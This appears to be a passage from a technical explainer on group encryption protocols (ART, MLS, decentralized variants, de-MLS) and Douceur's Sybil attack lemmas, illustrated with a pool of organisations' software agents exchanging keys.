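Designers of messaging apps faced this problem early, since phones are often offline. *On Ends-to-Ends Encryption* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and colleagues, 2018) describes two approaches they took. Some apps sent a separately encrypted copy of each message to every member, which is secure but takes more work as the group grows. Others, including WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, used "sender keys", where each member gives everyone else a key for its own messages and then encrypts each message only once. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger replaced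 these keys only when someone left the group, so a thief who copied a member's key could read that member's messages until then.

Suppose that on Wednesday a thief copies the entire memory of the laboratory's agent. Forward secrecy protects Tuesday's messages if the agent has deleted the keys it used for them. Post-compromise security protects Friday's messages if the agent refreshed its keys on Thursday and the thief did not interfere. Neither protects messages the pool sent between the theft and the refresh. Sender keys can offer forward secrecy but not post-compromise security, unless members keep sending new keys to everyone.

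Trees make the refresh take less work. Kim, Perrig and Tsudik had already combined trees of keys with Diffie–Hellman in *Simple and Fault-Tolerant Key Agreement for Dynamic Collaborative Groups* (2000). Each member holds a secret at a leaf of the tree. If two leaves under the same parent have secrets x and y, the parent's secret is g^(xy), which becomes its exponent one level up. The secret at the top is the group's key.

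With p = 23 and g = 5 again, let four members have secrets 2, 3, 5 and 7. The left pair's shared secret is 5⁶ = 8, the right pair's is 5³⁵ = 21, and the secret at the top is 5^(8×21) = 13. If the first member replaces its 2 with 9, the left pair's secret becomes 5²⁷ = 20 and the secret at the top becomes 2. The first member broadcasts two public values, 5⁹ = 11 and 5²⁰ = 12. Its neighbour needs the first, and the right pair needs only the second, from which it computes 12²¹ = 2. Nobody has to reply, and doubling the group adds only one value to the broadcast.

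Older tree protocols still needed several members online at the start, because an agent that sets up the group alone can't compute the key above two absent members without a secret from one of them. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues solved this with Asynchronous Ratcheting Trees (ART). Each member leaves a public key on a server in advance. The creator runs a one-sided key exchange with each key to make a leaf secret that only the creator and that member can compute. It then builds the whole tree, broadcasts the public values and deletes the leaf secrets. This requires extra trust in the creator at the beginning, because if an attacker has compromised the creator during setup, the group's keys are unsafe until every member has refreshed its leaf.

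ART also mixes each new tree key with the previous group key. Post-compromise security requires both. If group keys depended only on old secrets, an attacker who had stolen those secrets could compute every later key. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also cite a proof that stateless protocols can't provide post-compromise security.

### One update among eight members

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), the internet standard for group encryption, grew out of this work, and some agent software, such as SLIM, now uses it. The working group's first draft, by Barnes, set out ART alongside an alternative named TreeKEM. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (2023), the final text by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, follows the TreeKEM approach. The member making a change picks new secrets for the nodes above it and sends them to the others using public-key encryption, so members no longer combine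 two children's secrets to get the parent's.

Eight members, A to H, have this tree:

```
                root
            /          \
        ABCD            EFGH
       /    \          /    \
     AB      CD      EF      GH
    /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

Every node has a key pair. Everybody can see the public keys, but only the members below a node may know its private key. Member A knows only the private keys of nodes A, AB, ABCD and the root.

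Suppose A wants to refresh its keys:

1. It generates a new key pair for its own leaf.
2. It picks a random secret s₀ for node AB. From s₀ it derives s₁ for ABCD, and from s₁ it derives s₂ for the root. The derivation works in one direction only, so s₁ doesn't reveal s₀.
3. It turns each secret into a new key pair for that node.
4. It encrypts s₀ to B's public key, s₁ to CD's and s₂ to EFGH's, and broadcasts all three ciphertexts with the new public keys.

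B decrypts s₀ and derives the other two secrets. C and D decrypt s₁ and derive s₂. The remaining four decrypt s₂ directly. Each member now has the root's secret and exactly the private keys for the nodes above its own leaf. All eight delete the keys that A replaced.

A thief who copied A's old state can no longer compute the group key. The thief has the old private keys for A, AB, ABCD and the root, but A encrypted the new secrets to B, CD and EFGH, whose private keys A never held. If the thief also has B's keys, they can decrypt s₀ and keep computing the group key until B also refreshes.

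Three encryptions did the work of seven, since sending a new secret to each member separately would have taken one apiece. In a full tree of n members the count is log₂ n instead of n − 1:

| Members | Encryptions with a full tree | Encryptions one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 64 | 6 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 32,767 |

For the pool of six agents, a better reason than speed to use a tree is that any member can refresh its keys with a single broadcast while the others are offline. Speed matters little at that size, where the comparison is three against five.

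### When blank nodes spoil the count

The logarithmic scaling depends on every node having a key. MLS allows blank nodes, and a sender must encrypt separately to each of the nearest keys below a blank node to reach the members under it.

E knew the keys of EF, EFGH and the root, so removing E means deleting all three keys and leaving those nodes blank. If A commits the removal, its refresh supplies a new root key, but EF and EFGH stay blank. A must then encrypt to B, CD, F and GH, which makes four encryptions for seven members.

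The problem is worse in a new group. If A creates the group and adds the other seven members at once, only the nodes above A have keys. On its next refresh, A must encrypt to B, C, D, E, F, G and H separately, which takes seven encryptions, as many as it would need without the tree. The missing keys are filled in as other members refresh. After E refreshes, EF and EFGH have keys, and after C refreshes, CD has one too, so A again needs only three encryptions.

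A newcomer also adds work, because it doesn't yet have the private keys of the nodes above it. Until somebody refreshes those nodes, anyone encrypting to them must also send the newcomer a separate encrypted copy.

Alwen, Coretti and colleagues, in *Continuous Group Key Agreement with Active Security* (2020), call the logarithmic complexity "fair-weather". The complexity of the next operation can range from about log n to about n, depending on the group's history, although they think fairly mild assumptions about who is online are enough to keep it near log n. Those assumptions might not suit a pool whose agents exist for a single task, because steady removals would keep creating blank nodes.

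### The sixth agent joins

An MLS group goes through a sequence of epochs, each with its own members and secret. The pharmacy's agent enters the pool as follows.

The pharmacy's agent prepares a **KeyPackage**, a signed bundle containing its credential, the matching public signature key, a public encryption key for its future leaf, and a single-use public key that others can use to send it a first message. It leaves the bundle in a directory and can then go offline.

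The laboratory's agent downloads the KeyPackage and checks its signature, credential, and expiry date, and whether its keys differ from those of existing members. The agent then sends the group an Add proposal for the newcomer, which does not change the group by itself.

**Commit.** A member, here the laboratory's agent again, sends a Commit that puts the proposal into effect. Everyone places the newcomer at the leftmost empty leaf, the sixth of eight. The laboratory's agent can refresh its own keys in the same message. If the node above the other four members has a key, a single encryption to that key reaches all four.

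The laboratory's agent also encrypts a **Welcome** message to the newcomer's one-time key. The message describes the group and contains what the newcomer needs to compute the new epoch's secret. The newcomer checks every member's credential and verifies that members of the group set the keys in the tree. It then deletes the private half of its one-time key.

**New epoch.** Each of the six now derives the same secret:

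epoch secretₙ = F(init secretₙ₋₁, commit secretₙ, contextₙ)

The init secret comes from the previous epoch, and the commit secret comes from the top of the tree. The context includes the group's identifier, the epoch number, a hash of the whole tree with every member's credentials, and a running hash of every Commit so far. Because F is a one-way function, the pharmacy's agent can't read anything the pool sent before it joined.

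MLS uses the context to make members agree on who is in the group. If the hospital's agent listed six members and the insurer's agent listed seven, they would hash different trees, derive different secrets and be unable to read each other's messages. This prevents anyone from secretly adding a listener to the group's list while the other members keep exchanging messages as before.

MLS also lets a newcomer add itself to a group by writing a Commit, once a member has published a description of the group and a public key for it. Barnes and colleagues intend this for cases such as open groups, where newcomers don't need to ask permission. Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, point out that publishing the description authorises anyone who obtains it to join, unless the application has a stricter rule.

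### The sixth agent leaves

Suppose that a month later, the insurer wants to remove the pharmacy. One of the insurer's agents proposes removing the sixth leaf, and one of the hospital's agents commits the proposal. Everyone blanks that leaf and the nodes above it. The hospital's agent makes fresh secrets for its own path and encrypts them to the hospital's other agent, to the node above the insurer's two agents, and to the laboratory's agent. Each of the other four members can decrypt one of these three ciphertexts, but the pharmacy can't decrypt any of them. The pharmacy may see the Commit, and it still has the last epoch's init secret, but it can't compute the next epoch's without the new commit secret.

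The pharmacy's agent keeps whatever it read while it was a member. MLS requires members to delete each key as soon as they have used it, so that someone who breaks into a former member finds little, but a member can ignore this rule and still have its old keys after it leaves.

An agent can propose its own removal, but a member who is staying has to commit it. Outside bodies can also make proposals if the members have put them on an agreed list. For instance, a licensing board could propose removing the pharmacy, but a member would still have to commit the change.

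### What the proofs cover, and against whom

For ART, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls the network can't tell the group's keys from random strings. The proof covers forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only for the protocol's core without authentication. They checked authentication separately with Tamarin, an automated prover, on a model that treated the tree as a black box. They considered the combined protocol too complex for the proof techniques of the time. They left malicious members out of scope.

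For MLS, Bhargavan, Beurdouche and Naldurg, in *Formal Models and Verified Protocols for Group Messaging*, built a formal framework and reported both attacks and proofs for the emerging standard. Alwen and colleagues, working from a later draft, identified two assumptions behind previous proofs for this family of protocols:

- A thief who has copied a member's state does not use it to forge messages from that member before the member's next refresh.
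- When two members propose changes at once, the server delivers the same one to everybody and never splits the group.

Neither assumption is safe against a determined attacker. A thief with the laboratory's signature key could send a refresh in the laboratory's name before the real agent does. The group would then share its new secrets with the thief and lock out the real agent. Post-compromise security therefore works best against a thief who doesn't interfere, but it also forces one who does to keep interfering, which gives the victim more chances to notice.

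Alwen and colleagues dropped both assumptions and designed three protocols. One resists active attackers who choose their victims as they go, but a thief can still craft a message that some members accept and others reject. Another guarantees that if one member accepts a message, all do, but they proved it only against attackers who commit to much of their plan in advance. They believed their definitions were the first to give meaningful guarantees against a broad class of insiders. An insider in their model can send anything in the name of a member whose state has leaked, but can't register malformed or copied public keys as its own, which the pharmacy could try to do in practice.

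MLS offers some protection against insiders by design. Each member signs its messages, so the insurer's agent can't impersonate the hospital's, as it could if the pool relied on one shared key. Signatures also cover how members set up the tree. Without this, a member could plant a key in a branch where it has no leaf and keep using that key after being removed, because the group would blank only the nodes above the member's real leaf.

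None of these proofs guarantees secrecy against a current member. An agent with the epoch's keys can publish them or pass on what it reads. Refreshing keys won't help if planted text has changed how an agent behaves, because that agent receives the new keys along with everyone else.

The protection also depends on how often members refresh. Barnes and colleagues consider intervals of hours or days normal, but an agent can send many messages in that time. An agent that belongs to several pools has to refresh in each one, because an update in one doesn't protect the others.

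### Where the trusted party comes back

MLS has no group manager, and any member can make any change. But it assumes two services, which Beurdouche and colleagues treat very differently.

The authentication service ties names to signature keys. It issues credentials, lets members check them, and confirms that a replacement credential belongs to the same member as the old one. MLS's security depends on this service, and whoever compromises it can impersonate members. The pool could use certificate authorities, a public log of keys, or staff who compare key fingerprints by hand, so MLS leaves open where a first key comes from. But all members have to apply the same rules for accepting credentials. If the hospital's agents accept a certificate that the insurer's agents reject, they may disagree about whether a Commit is valid and end up in different epochs, unable to read each other's messages.

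The delivery service stores KeyPackages and delivers messages. MLS requires little trust in it, since even a malicious one can't read messages or add itself to the group. But the members need something to put their Commits in order, because two Commits sent at the same moment start from the same epoch, and only one can define the next. Most delivery services will use a server to set one order for everyone. The members then apply the first valid Commit and ignore the other.

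Whoever runs that server can block changes. If the pharmacy ran it, the pharmacy could hold back the Commit that removes its own agent. A malicious server could also split the pool by delivering different Commits to different members. Members can detect the split by using another channel to compare a short value that each derives from the epoch's secret. An agent that has lost track of the group's state might rejoin automatically from a description of the group that the server supplies, and the server could supply an old one in which a thief's keys are still valid.

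Members can do without an ordering server if they agree on a rule for choosing between competing Commits. They must then either wait after each Commit in case a competing one arrives or keep old keys for a while in case they have to return to an earlier state, and keeping old keys weakens forward secrecy. Weidner (2021) instead designed a different protocol for networks with no central node.

Beurdouche and colleagues leave admission out of MLS. The application must decide who may add or remove members and make sure that every member enforces the same policy. The three organisations in the pool could require a majority vote, appoint an administrator, or let anyone in. If they set no rule, the laboratory's agent could admit the pharmacy's without asking anybody. The pharmacy's agent could then add five more of the pharmacy's agents, because MLS requires members to have different signature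 keys but lets them share an operator.

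## Group keys when no server orders the changes

An MLS group needs its Commits in a single order, which a server usually supplies. Suppose the six agents have no such server and are all in epoch 7. The laboratory's agent commits a routine refresh of its keys just as one of the insurer's agents commits the removal of the pharmacy's agent. The hospital's two agents receive the refresh first, while the insurer's other agent receives the removal first. Each applies the Commit it has, moves to epoch 8 and deletes the keys of epoch 7. The pool now has two versions of epoch 8, with different secrets and different members. When the other Commit arrives, the agents cannot apply it because they have deleted the epoch 7 keys required to process it.

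Cryptographers call this a fork. MLS numbers its epochs with a plain integer, so a message marked "epoch 8" could belong to either branch (Kohbrok, 2025, *Decentralized Messaging Layer Security*).

Agents can repair a fork by keeping the keys of epoch 7 for a while, in case a second Commit arrives, but this weakens forward secrecy. Suppose a thief has recorded the pool's traffic since Monday and copies the memory of one of the hospital's agents on Friday. If the agent still has Monday's epoch 7 keys, the thief can use them to decrypt the recorded Commit, recompute the secret of epoch 8 and read that epoch's messages, even though the agent has already deleted the epoch 8 keys. The thief can continue in this way up to the point where the agent refreshed its own keys.

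Members could instead vote on which Commit counts, but a vote can stall when the network splits. If the hospital and the laboratory can reach each other but not the insurer and the pharmacy, each side has three agents and neither has a majority. *Key Agreement for Decentralized Secure Group Messaging with Strong Security Guarantees* (Weidner, Kleppmann and colleagues, 2021) considers protesters at two sites whose phones can connect only locally. Its protocol is meant to let the people at each site keep exchanging messages and changing the membership, which rules out both a central server and majority voting.

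### A key sequence for each member

The protocol gives each member its own ratchet instead of using a single group key. A ratchet is a one-way chain of secrets that produces the keys for that member's messages, and every other member keeps a copy of it. All members must advance their copies of the hospital's ratchet in the same order, but the hospital's agent can choose that order by itself.

The protocol runs on top of authenticated causal broadcast. Each message carries a signature and information showing which earlier messages its sender had processed. A receiver holds the message until it has processed those earlier ones, so nobody handles a reply before the request. If two members send messages without having seen each other's, the messages are concurrent, and receivers may process them in either order.

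When the hospital's agent H refreshes its keys, the following happens:

1. H picks a random seed and sends it to each of the other five agents over a pairwise channel, an encrypted link between two members.
2. Each agent derives a separate secret for every member i, mᵢ = F(seed, i), where F is a one-way function. It then deletes the seed.
3. Everyone mixes m_H into their copy of H's ratchet, which gives H new keys for sending.
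4. Each recipient broadcasts an acknowledgement and mixes its own secret into its own ratchet. When the others see the laboratory's acknowledgement, for example, they mix m_L into their copies of the laboratory's ratchet.

Five pairwise messages and five acknowledgements renew the sending keys of all six agents. With the sender keys that some messaging apps use, every member must send a new key to every other member, which takes 30 pairwise messages. A group of 128 members needs 127 pairwise messages and 127 acknowledgements, compared with 16,256 pairwise messages using sender keys.

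If the laboratory's agent L refreshes at the same time as H, H mixes in its own seed first and L's seed when it acknowledges L's refresh. L likewise mixes in its own seed first and H's when it acknowledges H's refresh. The two ratchets absorb the seeds in different orders, but everyone can follow both because each agent's messages show the order for its own ratchet. Both refreshes take effect, whereas in MLS the group can accept only one of two competing Commits.

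To remove a member, an agent does a refresh but sends the seed to everyone except that member. To add a member, an agent sends the newcomer a welcome with its own ratchet state and the history of membership changes. The other members then send the newcomer their ratchet states. The newcomer can't run the ratchets backwards to read old messages.

If H refreshes just as L admits the pharmacy's agent, H doesn't yet know about the newcomer and sends it no seed. An insurer's agent that has already processed the admission then forwards its own derived secret to the pharmacy's agent along with its acknowledgement, so the newcomer can follow the insurer's ratchet without seeing the seed.

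### What this costs

However, the work of a refresh or removal grows in proportion to the size of the group. The last column of the table gives the total that all 128 members sent in a test of the prototype.

| Operation | Sender's encryptions in MLS, full tree | Sender's encryptions, Weidner and colleagues | Data sent in the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh keys | about log₂ n | n − 1 | 39.6 kB |
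| Remove a member | about log₂ n | n − 2 | 39.3 kB |
| Add a member | about log₂ n | 1, plus 1 by each other member | 75.5 kB |

Weidner and colleagues wrote the prototype in about 3,500 lines of Java and tested groups of 8 to 128 members. Creating a group of 128 generated 43.4 kB of traffic. No operation used more than 100 milliseconds of processor time per member on average, and in groups of up to 64 every operation stayed below 50 milliseconds. An ordinary message took less than a millisecond and added 139 bytes, regardless of group size. In theory, each recipient of a refresh does a fixed amount of public-key work, but the measured time grew with the group because every member checked a signature on every acknowledgement. Members can avoid most of those checks by attaching acknowledgements to the next message they send.

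All the members in these tests were threads in one program on one computer, sharing data in memory, so the figures leave out network delays and lost messages. They do suggest that computing power would not be an obstacle for a pool of six, or even a hundred, but storage might be. A member keeps some secrets from each refresh until every member has acknowledged it, so an agent that finishes its task and disappears without leaving the group would make the others' stored state grow indefinitely.

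MLS can handle groups of up to 50,000 members, but this protocol would be impractical at that size. Weidner and colleagues argue that confidentiality means little in a group of thousands, because an adversary could easily get somebody into it.

The logarithm in the MLS column is also optimistic when several members want to refresh at once. In MLS they can each propose a new key for their own leaf, and one member then commits all the proposals together. But nobody has made new keys for the nodes above those leaves, so the group blanks them, apart from any on the committer's own path, and later Commits need more encryptions. Auerbach, Cueto Noval and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Group-Key Agreement*, calculated what happens when random members propose and commit. If a group of N members repeats a cycle of P proposals and C Commits, the average size of a Commit grows at least as fast as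 Nᵉ, where

e = log₂(1 + P / (P + C))

With one proposal per Commit, e is about 0.58, so the size grows faster than √N. With ten proposals per Commit, e is 0.93, which is close to having no tree. *Towards Efficient Secure Group Messaging* (Cueto Noval, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, also gives a lower bound of (log₂² N − log₂ N)/4 for smaller groups with one proposal per Commit. For 1,024 members, that is at least 22.5 encryptions on average, compared with 10 for a full tree.

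Auerbach and colleagues also designed a variant that brings the average back to the order of log N when each Commit has only a few proposals. Members who propose a refresh also replace the keys on their own path, stopping a few levels below the root. The group still has to blank the few nodes above that point, except any on the committer's path. Random paths seldom meet lower down, but if two do, the group blanks them from the meeting point upwards. The worst case is still linear. Neither the original nor the variant lets two Commits take effect at once, so the group still needs somebody to order them.

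Concurrent refreshes also require a minimum amount of communication. Cueto Noval describes an earlier proof that if all n members refresh at once without coordinating, they must send at least n(n − 1) messages to recover within two rounds from a theft of all their keys. The proof covers protocols built from standard tools such as public-key encryption. Groups that can wait longer to recover can send less.

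### What the security theorem assumes

Weidner and colleagues proved that an attacker can barely distinguish a member's fresh secrets from random strings. Their bound on the attacker's advantage is

2q · (n²·ε + q·n·t / 2^λ + qn(qn − 1) / 2^(λ+1))

Here q is the number of actions the attacker takes, such as delivering a message or stealing a member's keys. The number of identities is n, the attacker's running time is t, and the length of the random secrets in bits is λ. The best advantage any attacker can get against the pairwise channels is ε. With six agents and a million actions, the bound multiplies ε by 72 million, so those channels need a wide margin of safety.

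The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The attacker plans every action in advance, without reacting to what it sees.
- The function F behaves like a random function.
- Members have each other's correct public keys.
- Members follow the protocol, and a thief doesn't impersonate a victim before the victim's next refresh.
- Members who have received the same membership changes compute the same list of members, and no removal readmits anybody as a side effect.

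A dishonest pharmacy could break the fourth condition by sending different seeds to different agents, which would leave them unable to read some of each other's messages. It could not use this to stay in the group, because when the others remove it, they send the new seed over pairwise channels that the pharmacy's earlier messages did not affect.

Concurrency also slightly weakens recovery from key theft. If a thief has the keys of two members and both refresh concurrently, the thief can still learn the group's keys until someone who has seen both refreshes makes another refresh or removal. If only one member's keys are stolen, that member's next refresh is enough for recovery, even if others refresh concurrently.

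### Two members remove each other

Suppose the laboratory's agent decides that the pharmacy's agent is misbehaving and removes it. At the same moment, the pharmacy's agent removes the laboratory's. Both were members when they sent the removal messages, so both signatures are valid.

The hospital's two agents receive the laboratory's message first, so they remove the pharmacy and then ignore its removal of the laboratory, since it comes from a non-member. The insurer's two agents receive the pharmacy's message first and do the reverse. The hospital's agents now count the laboratory as a member but not the pharmacy, and the insurer's agents count the pharmacy but not the laboratory. Resending the messages won't help, because every agent already has both.

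Weidner and colleagues leave the decision to a separate membership function, which takes the set of membership changes and their causal order and returns the list of members. It must return the same list whatever order the messages arrived in, which is enough to make the hospital and the insurer agree. But many functions meet that requirement, and they return different lists.

One rule comes from Matrix, a decentralised messaging network, which puts removals before other changes and then sorts them by the time written in each message. If the laboratory's removal has the earlier time, the pharmacy is removed and the removal it sent has no effect. But senders write those times themselves, so the pharmacy could backdate its message.

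Weidner and colleagues also mention conflict-free replicated data types, data structures whose copies end up identical however the updates arrive. These guarantee agreement, but the designer still chooses what everyone will agree on. For example, the pool could let both removals stand, and the laboratory and the pharmacy would both leave. A member that learns of its removal could then remove the member responsible, by sending a removal that doesn't acknowledge the one it has just seen.

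A third possibility is to let only administrators remove members. This settles the dispute if exactly one of the two is an administrator, but it brings back a party with special authority, and two administrators could still remove each other.

The choice affects how much of the theorem applies. Under the timestamp rule, an insurer's agent that has already dropped the laboratory would have to readmit it when the earlier-dated removal arrives, and the theorem excludes readmission as a side effect. If both removals stand, nobody is readmitted, but the laboratory and the pharmacy each sent their seed to everyone except the other. Between them they have both seeds, so they could read the next messages if they colluded. One of the remaining four has to refresh before anyone sends anything confidential.

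Cryptography can show that each agent sent its removal message and that neither message acknowledged the other, but not which agent was misbehaving. The four organisations therefore have to choose a rule on other grounds, preferably before they need it.

### Safer ways to keep old keys

Other researchers kept the MLS tree and tried to make forks less harmful. *Fork-Resilient Continuous Group Key Agreement* (Alwen, Mularczyk and Tselekounis, 2023) defines a kind of group key agreement that lets members process many more messages out of order. It gives two constructions, a practical one based on MLS and one with optimal security that is efficient only in theory. It also includes a basic proof-of-concept procedure for resolving forks.

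Kohbrok's draft standard, Decentralized MLS, turns the practical construction into a specification. It relies on a puncturable function, which a member can alter after each use so that it never gives the same output again. Such a function can be built from a tree of secrets, in which a member can compute the two children from their parent but can't compute the parent from the children. Suppose the tree has four leaves, 00, 01, 10 and 11. To use leaf 01, a member computes nodes 0 and 1 from the root, then leaves 00 and 01 from node 0. It then deletes the root, node 0 and leaf 01, but keeps node 1 and leaf 00. It can still get the other three leaves, but neither the member nor someone who later steals its stored secrets can recover 01.

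In Decentralized MLS, each Commit selects its own leaf, which supplies the init secret for the next epoch. After an agent applies the laboratory's Commit to epoch 7, it can keep the punctured state to apply the insurer's Commit if that arrives later. Someone who steals this state can't recompute the init secret that the laboratory's Commit used. According to Xue (2026), *Distributed and Decentralized Uses of MLS*, a member needs roughly 10 kB of storage for each Commit whose old state it keeps, and every message needs an extra 32-byte label identifying its branch.

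Puncturing gives only partial protection. It doesn't protect the old private keys of the MLS tree, which members must also keep and to which other members may go on encrypting. Kohbrok therefore considers the scheme less safe than ordinary MLS with prompt deletion, and advises groups to resolve forks quickly.

The draft doesn't specify which branch the group should keep. A version from June 2025 included an example with several cooperating servers, in which Kohbrok chose the branch whose first differing Commit had the higher confirmation tag, a short code that each Commit carries. This makes the choice close to random. If the pharmacy's removal were on the discarded branch, the pharmacy would be back in the group until somebody removed it again. A member could presumably also generate many versions of its Commit and send the one with the highest tag. The October 2025 version dropped the example.

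Distributed MLS is closer to the approach of Weidner and colleagues. Each member controls the order of changes to the keys that protect its own messages, so the network doesn't have to deliver everything in one order. However, refreshing keys again takes work proportional to the group's size. Xue recommends Distributed MLS for networks whose connections keep changing, Decentralized MLS for federations of servers that occasionally lose contact, and plain MLS wherever the members can practically agree on an order.

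None of these drafts is a standard. Kohbrok's draft and *Distributed MLS* (Xue, Lukefahr and Hale, 2025) both expired in April 2026. The comparison draft was on the MLS working group's agenda in July 2026 and will expire on 28 December unless someone renews it.

Another remedy is to remove the forked member and add it again. Under XMTP's *XIP-68*, a proposal for a messaging network, each installation compares its own log of Commits with a shared one. If the logs conflict, the installation sends a request for the group's "superadmins" to remove and re-add it. This repairs the keys but relies on members with special powers.

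### Agreeing on an order

A pool can also replace the server with an agreement among its members, as the software de-MLS from the research group Vac does. De-MLS is separate from Kohbrok's draft despite the similar name. In Vac's *Decentralized Message Layer Security (De-MLS) with Waku*, a member called a steward collects requests to join, the members vote on each one, and the steward issues a Commit for those that pass. Only one steward handles the changes in an epoch, so honest members don't produce competing Commits. Messages travel over Waku, a peer-to-peer network.

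Doing without a server caused unexpected difficulties. Vac first considered using a blockchain as the directory of KeyPackages, but each KeyPackage should be deleted after its single use, and blockchain entries can't be deleted. Newcomers therefore have to be online and send their KeyPackages to the steward themselves. The voting also needs a default answer for members who stay silent, and any default will favour one side.

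Vac measured how long a steward takes to prepare the Commit and Welcome messages on an Apple M3 Pro chip. It took 1.9 milliseconds for a group of 10, 14 milliseconds for 100, 412 milliseconds for 1,000, and 60 to 90 seconds for 10,000. The last tenfold increase in group size multiplied the time by roughly 150 to 220. These times exclude network delay and the other members' work, and they assume the steward already has the KeyPackages. They are therefore a poor guide to the delay in a real pool, where waiting for votes would probably take longer than the cryptography.

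The steward is also an obvious target for anyone who wants to stop a group from changing its membership. In Vac's *IFT Research Call, September 24th 2025* (2025), the developers worried about this mainly for very large groups, since only members can see the proposals, and considered backup stewards an important safeguard. By then, Vac (2025) had published a specification for several stewards and planned to implement it in the last quarter of that year. In 2026, the project released the software package *de-mls 3.0.0* (docs.rs). Its source code includes a desktop application and tests of the voting code.

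### The jobs that remain

These designs take over one of a central party's jobs, ordering changes to the group. The protocol of Weidner and colleagues does this most thoroughly because it needs neither a server nor a vote, even while the network is split. De-MLS still needs a vote and a working steward. Decentralized MLS lets members continue when they disagree about the order, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

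Neither design settles how to vouch for a member's key. Weidner and colleagues assume that members can get each other's correct public keys, perhaps by scanning codes in person or reading a short code over the phone, and leave the details out of scope. In de-MLS, the steward checks that a newcomer's KeyPackage has a valid signature, but someone still has to establish that the signing key belongs to the pharmacy.

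The pool still has to decide whom to admit. The membership function can enforce a rule about who may add members, but the organisations must supply the rule. De-MLS puts additions to a vote, but a Sybil attack could still change the result.

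## The proof that one party can pose as many

A vote on newcomers means little unless each voter is a different party, and valid keys alone can't prove that. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that strangers in a large open network cannot establish this remotely without some kind of authority. The argument rests on four lemmas with very short proofs.

### A setting that favours the defenders

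Douceur deliberately chose a model that favors honest parties, because if their defenses fail there, they can't expect to do better on a real network. Every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, nobody can block anybody else, and public-key cryptography works. An honest party presents one identity, such as the hash of a public key. A faulty party may present as many as its resources allow. No direct cables connect the parties, because a cable would identify whoever is at the other end.

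Without a trusted agency, the hospital's agent can learn about a stranger only from its own tests or from parties it has already accepted. A test of whether strangers are separate parties must demand something that one party could not do alone, so it works only if resources are limited.

### Four lemmas

The first lemma is that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ρ identities, rounded down. A test must be easy enough for that member to pass, so the stronger party can do the work of several such members at once. If the laboratory's agent runs on a laptop and the pharmacy rents a machine 64 times as powerful, the pharmacy can present 64 identities.

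A good test can at least hold the pharmacy to 64. Douceur describes three:

- The hospital accepts only replies that arrive within a short interval, which limits what one network connection can send.
- It gives each identity a large amount of unique, incompressible data to store and later asks for excerpts.
- It picks a random number y and asks for an x and a z such that the hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zero bits. The applicant can only guess, and the expected work doubles with each extra bit, but the hospital can check the answer with a single hash.

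The second lemma is that these tests work only if every identity takes them at the same time. If the hospital tests applicants one after another, a single party can present any number of identities by reusing the same resources for each. Storage is a partial exception because the hospital can keep asking for excerpts of the test data, but that data then permanently fills most of everyone's disk space.

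In the third lemma, the hospital accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. If q faulty parties get in, they can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. A smaller group F can do the same if its members together have the resources of q + |F| minimal parties. Each member presents as many identities as its resources allow, and rounding down loses less than one identity per member, so the group still has at least q. For q = 3, two parties that each have 2.5 times the resources of a minimal party can present two identities each, for a total of four.

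The fourth lemma shows that a single faulty party with the minimum resources can obtain multiple identities when each honest member tests applicants whenever it likes. If C is the set of honest members, the party can obtain |C|/q identities, rounded down. With |C| = 100 and q = 10, it divides the members into ten groups of ten. It presents one identity to the first group and passes all ten members' tests, then uses the same resources to present a second identity to the second group. After ten rounds it has ten identities, each vouched for by ten honest members who carried out their tests correctly.

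A system that tolerates one third of its identities being faulty would then tolerate only (1/3)/10, or one thirtieth, of its parties being faulty. Douceur's calculation leaves the extra identities out of the total. Counting them gives a slightly higher limit of one party in 21, since one faulty party with ten identities and 20 honest parties with one each make 30 identities, a third of them faulty.

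The members can close this gap by all testing at the same time. This is feasible with puzzles, because an applicant can combine many members' challenges and solve them together. It probably isn't with storage, because disk space that holds one member's data can't also hold another's.

### What follows, and for whom

Douceur concludes that without a logically centralised authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under Douceur's "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination among entities". Three conditions would have to hold together:

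- All parties have nearly the same resources.
- All members test all identities simultaneously.
- The number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty parties in the whole system.

The lemmas prove what an attacker can do when these conditions fail. Douceur also judged that no large system can meet the conditions. He did not prove this, but it is hard to dispute now that anyone can rent computing power by the hour.

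The term "logically centralised" covers more than certificate companies. Douceur points out that a system identifying machines by their internet addresses relies on ICANN, which oversees address allocation, and that a system using keys built into hardware relies on the company behind the hardware. Designers can easily overlook this dependence. One storage system assumed that addresses were centrally allocated, and a proposed privacy feature for the newer IPv6 addresses would have removed much of the protection that central allocation provided.

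The result applies only to parties that do not already know each other. Yu, in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011), notes that older distributed systems, such as airline reservation networks, did not face the problem because an administrator added each machine. The hospital, the insurer and the laboratory are in a similar position because they know each other from contracts and offices, so none of them could pose as two additional organisations. If they count votes by organisation, the pharmacy gains nothing by sending six agents. The lemmas matter if they count votes by agent, or if they admit organisations that nobody in the pool has dealt with.

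### Tests of computing power, location and money

Every defence among strangers replaces trust in the authority with some other assumption. Resource tests assume that no attacker has much more computing power than the weakest honest member. Yu thinks they deter only casual attackers, since a determined one can easily have far more power than an honest user with an outdated PC. Tests that need human attention are no better, since Yu found in 2011 that solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, cost just a few dollars.

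Bazzi and Konjevod observe in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks* that Douceur's model leaves out location. Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are a distance d apart, and the only attacker is less than d/2 from A and therefore more than d/2 from B. The attacker can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't answer faster than a signal travels, so none of its identities can appear to be within d/2 of B. A member that gives the same job to one identity within d/2 of A and another within d/2 of B has therefore reached two different parties.

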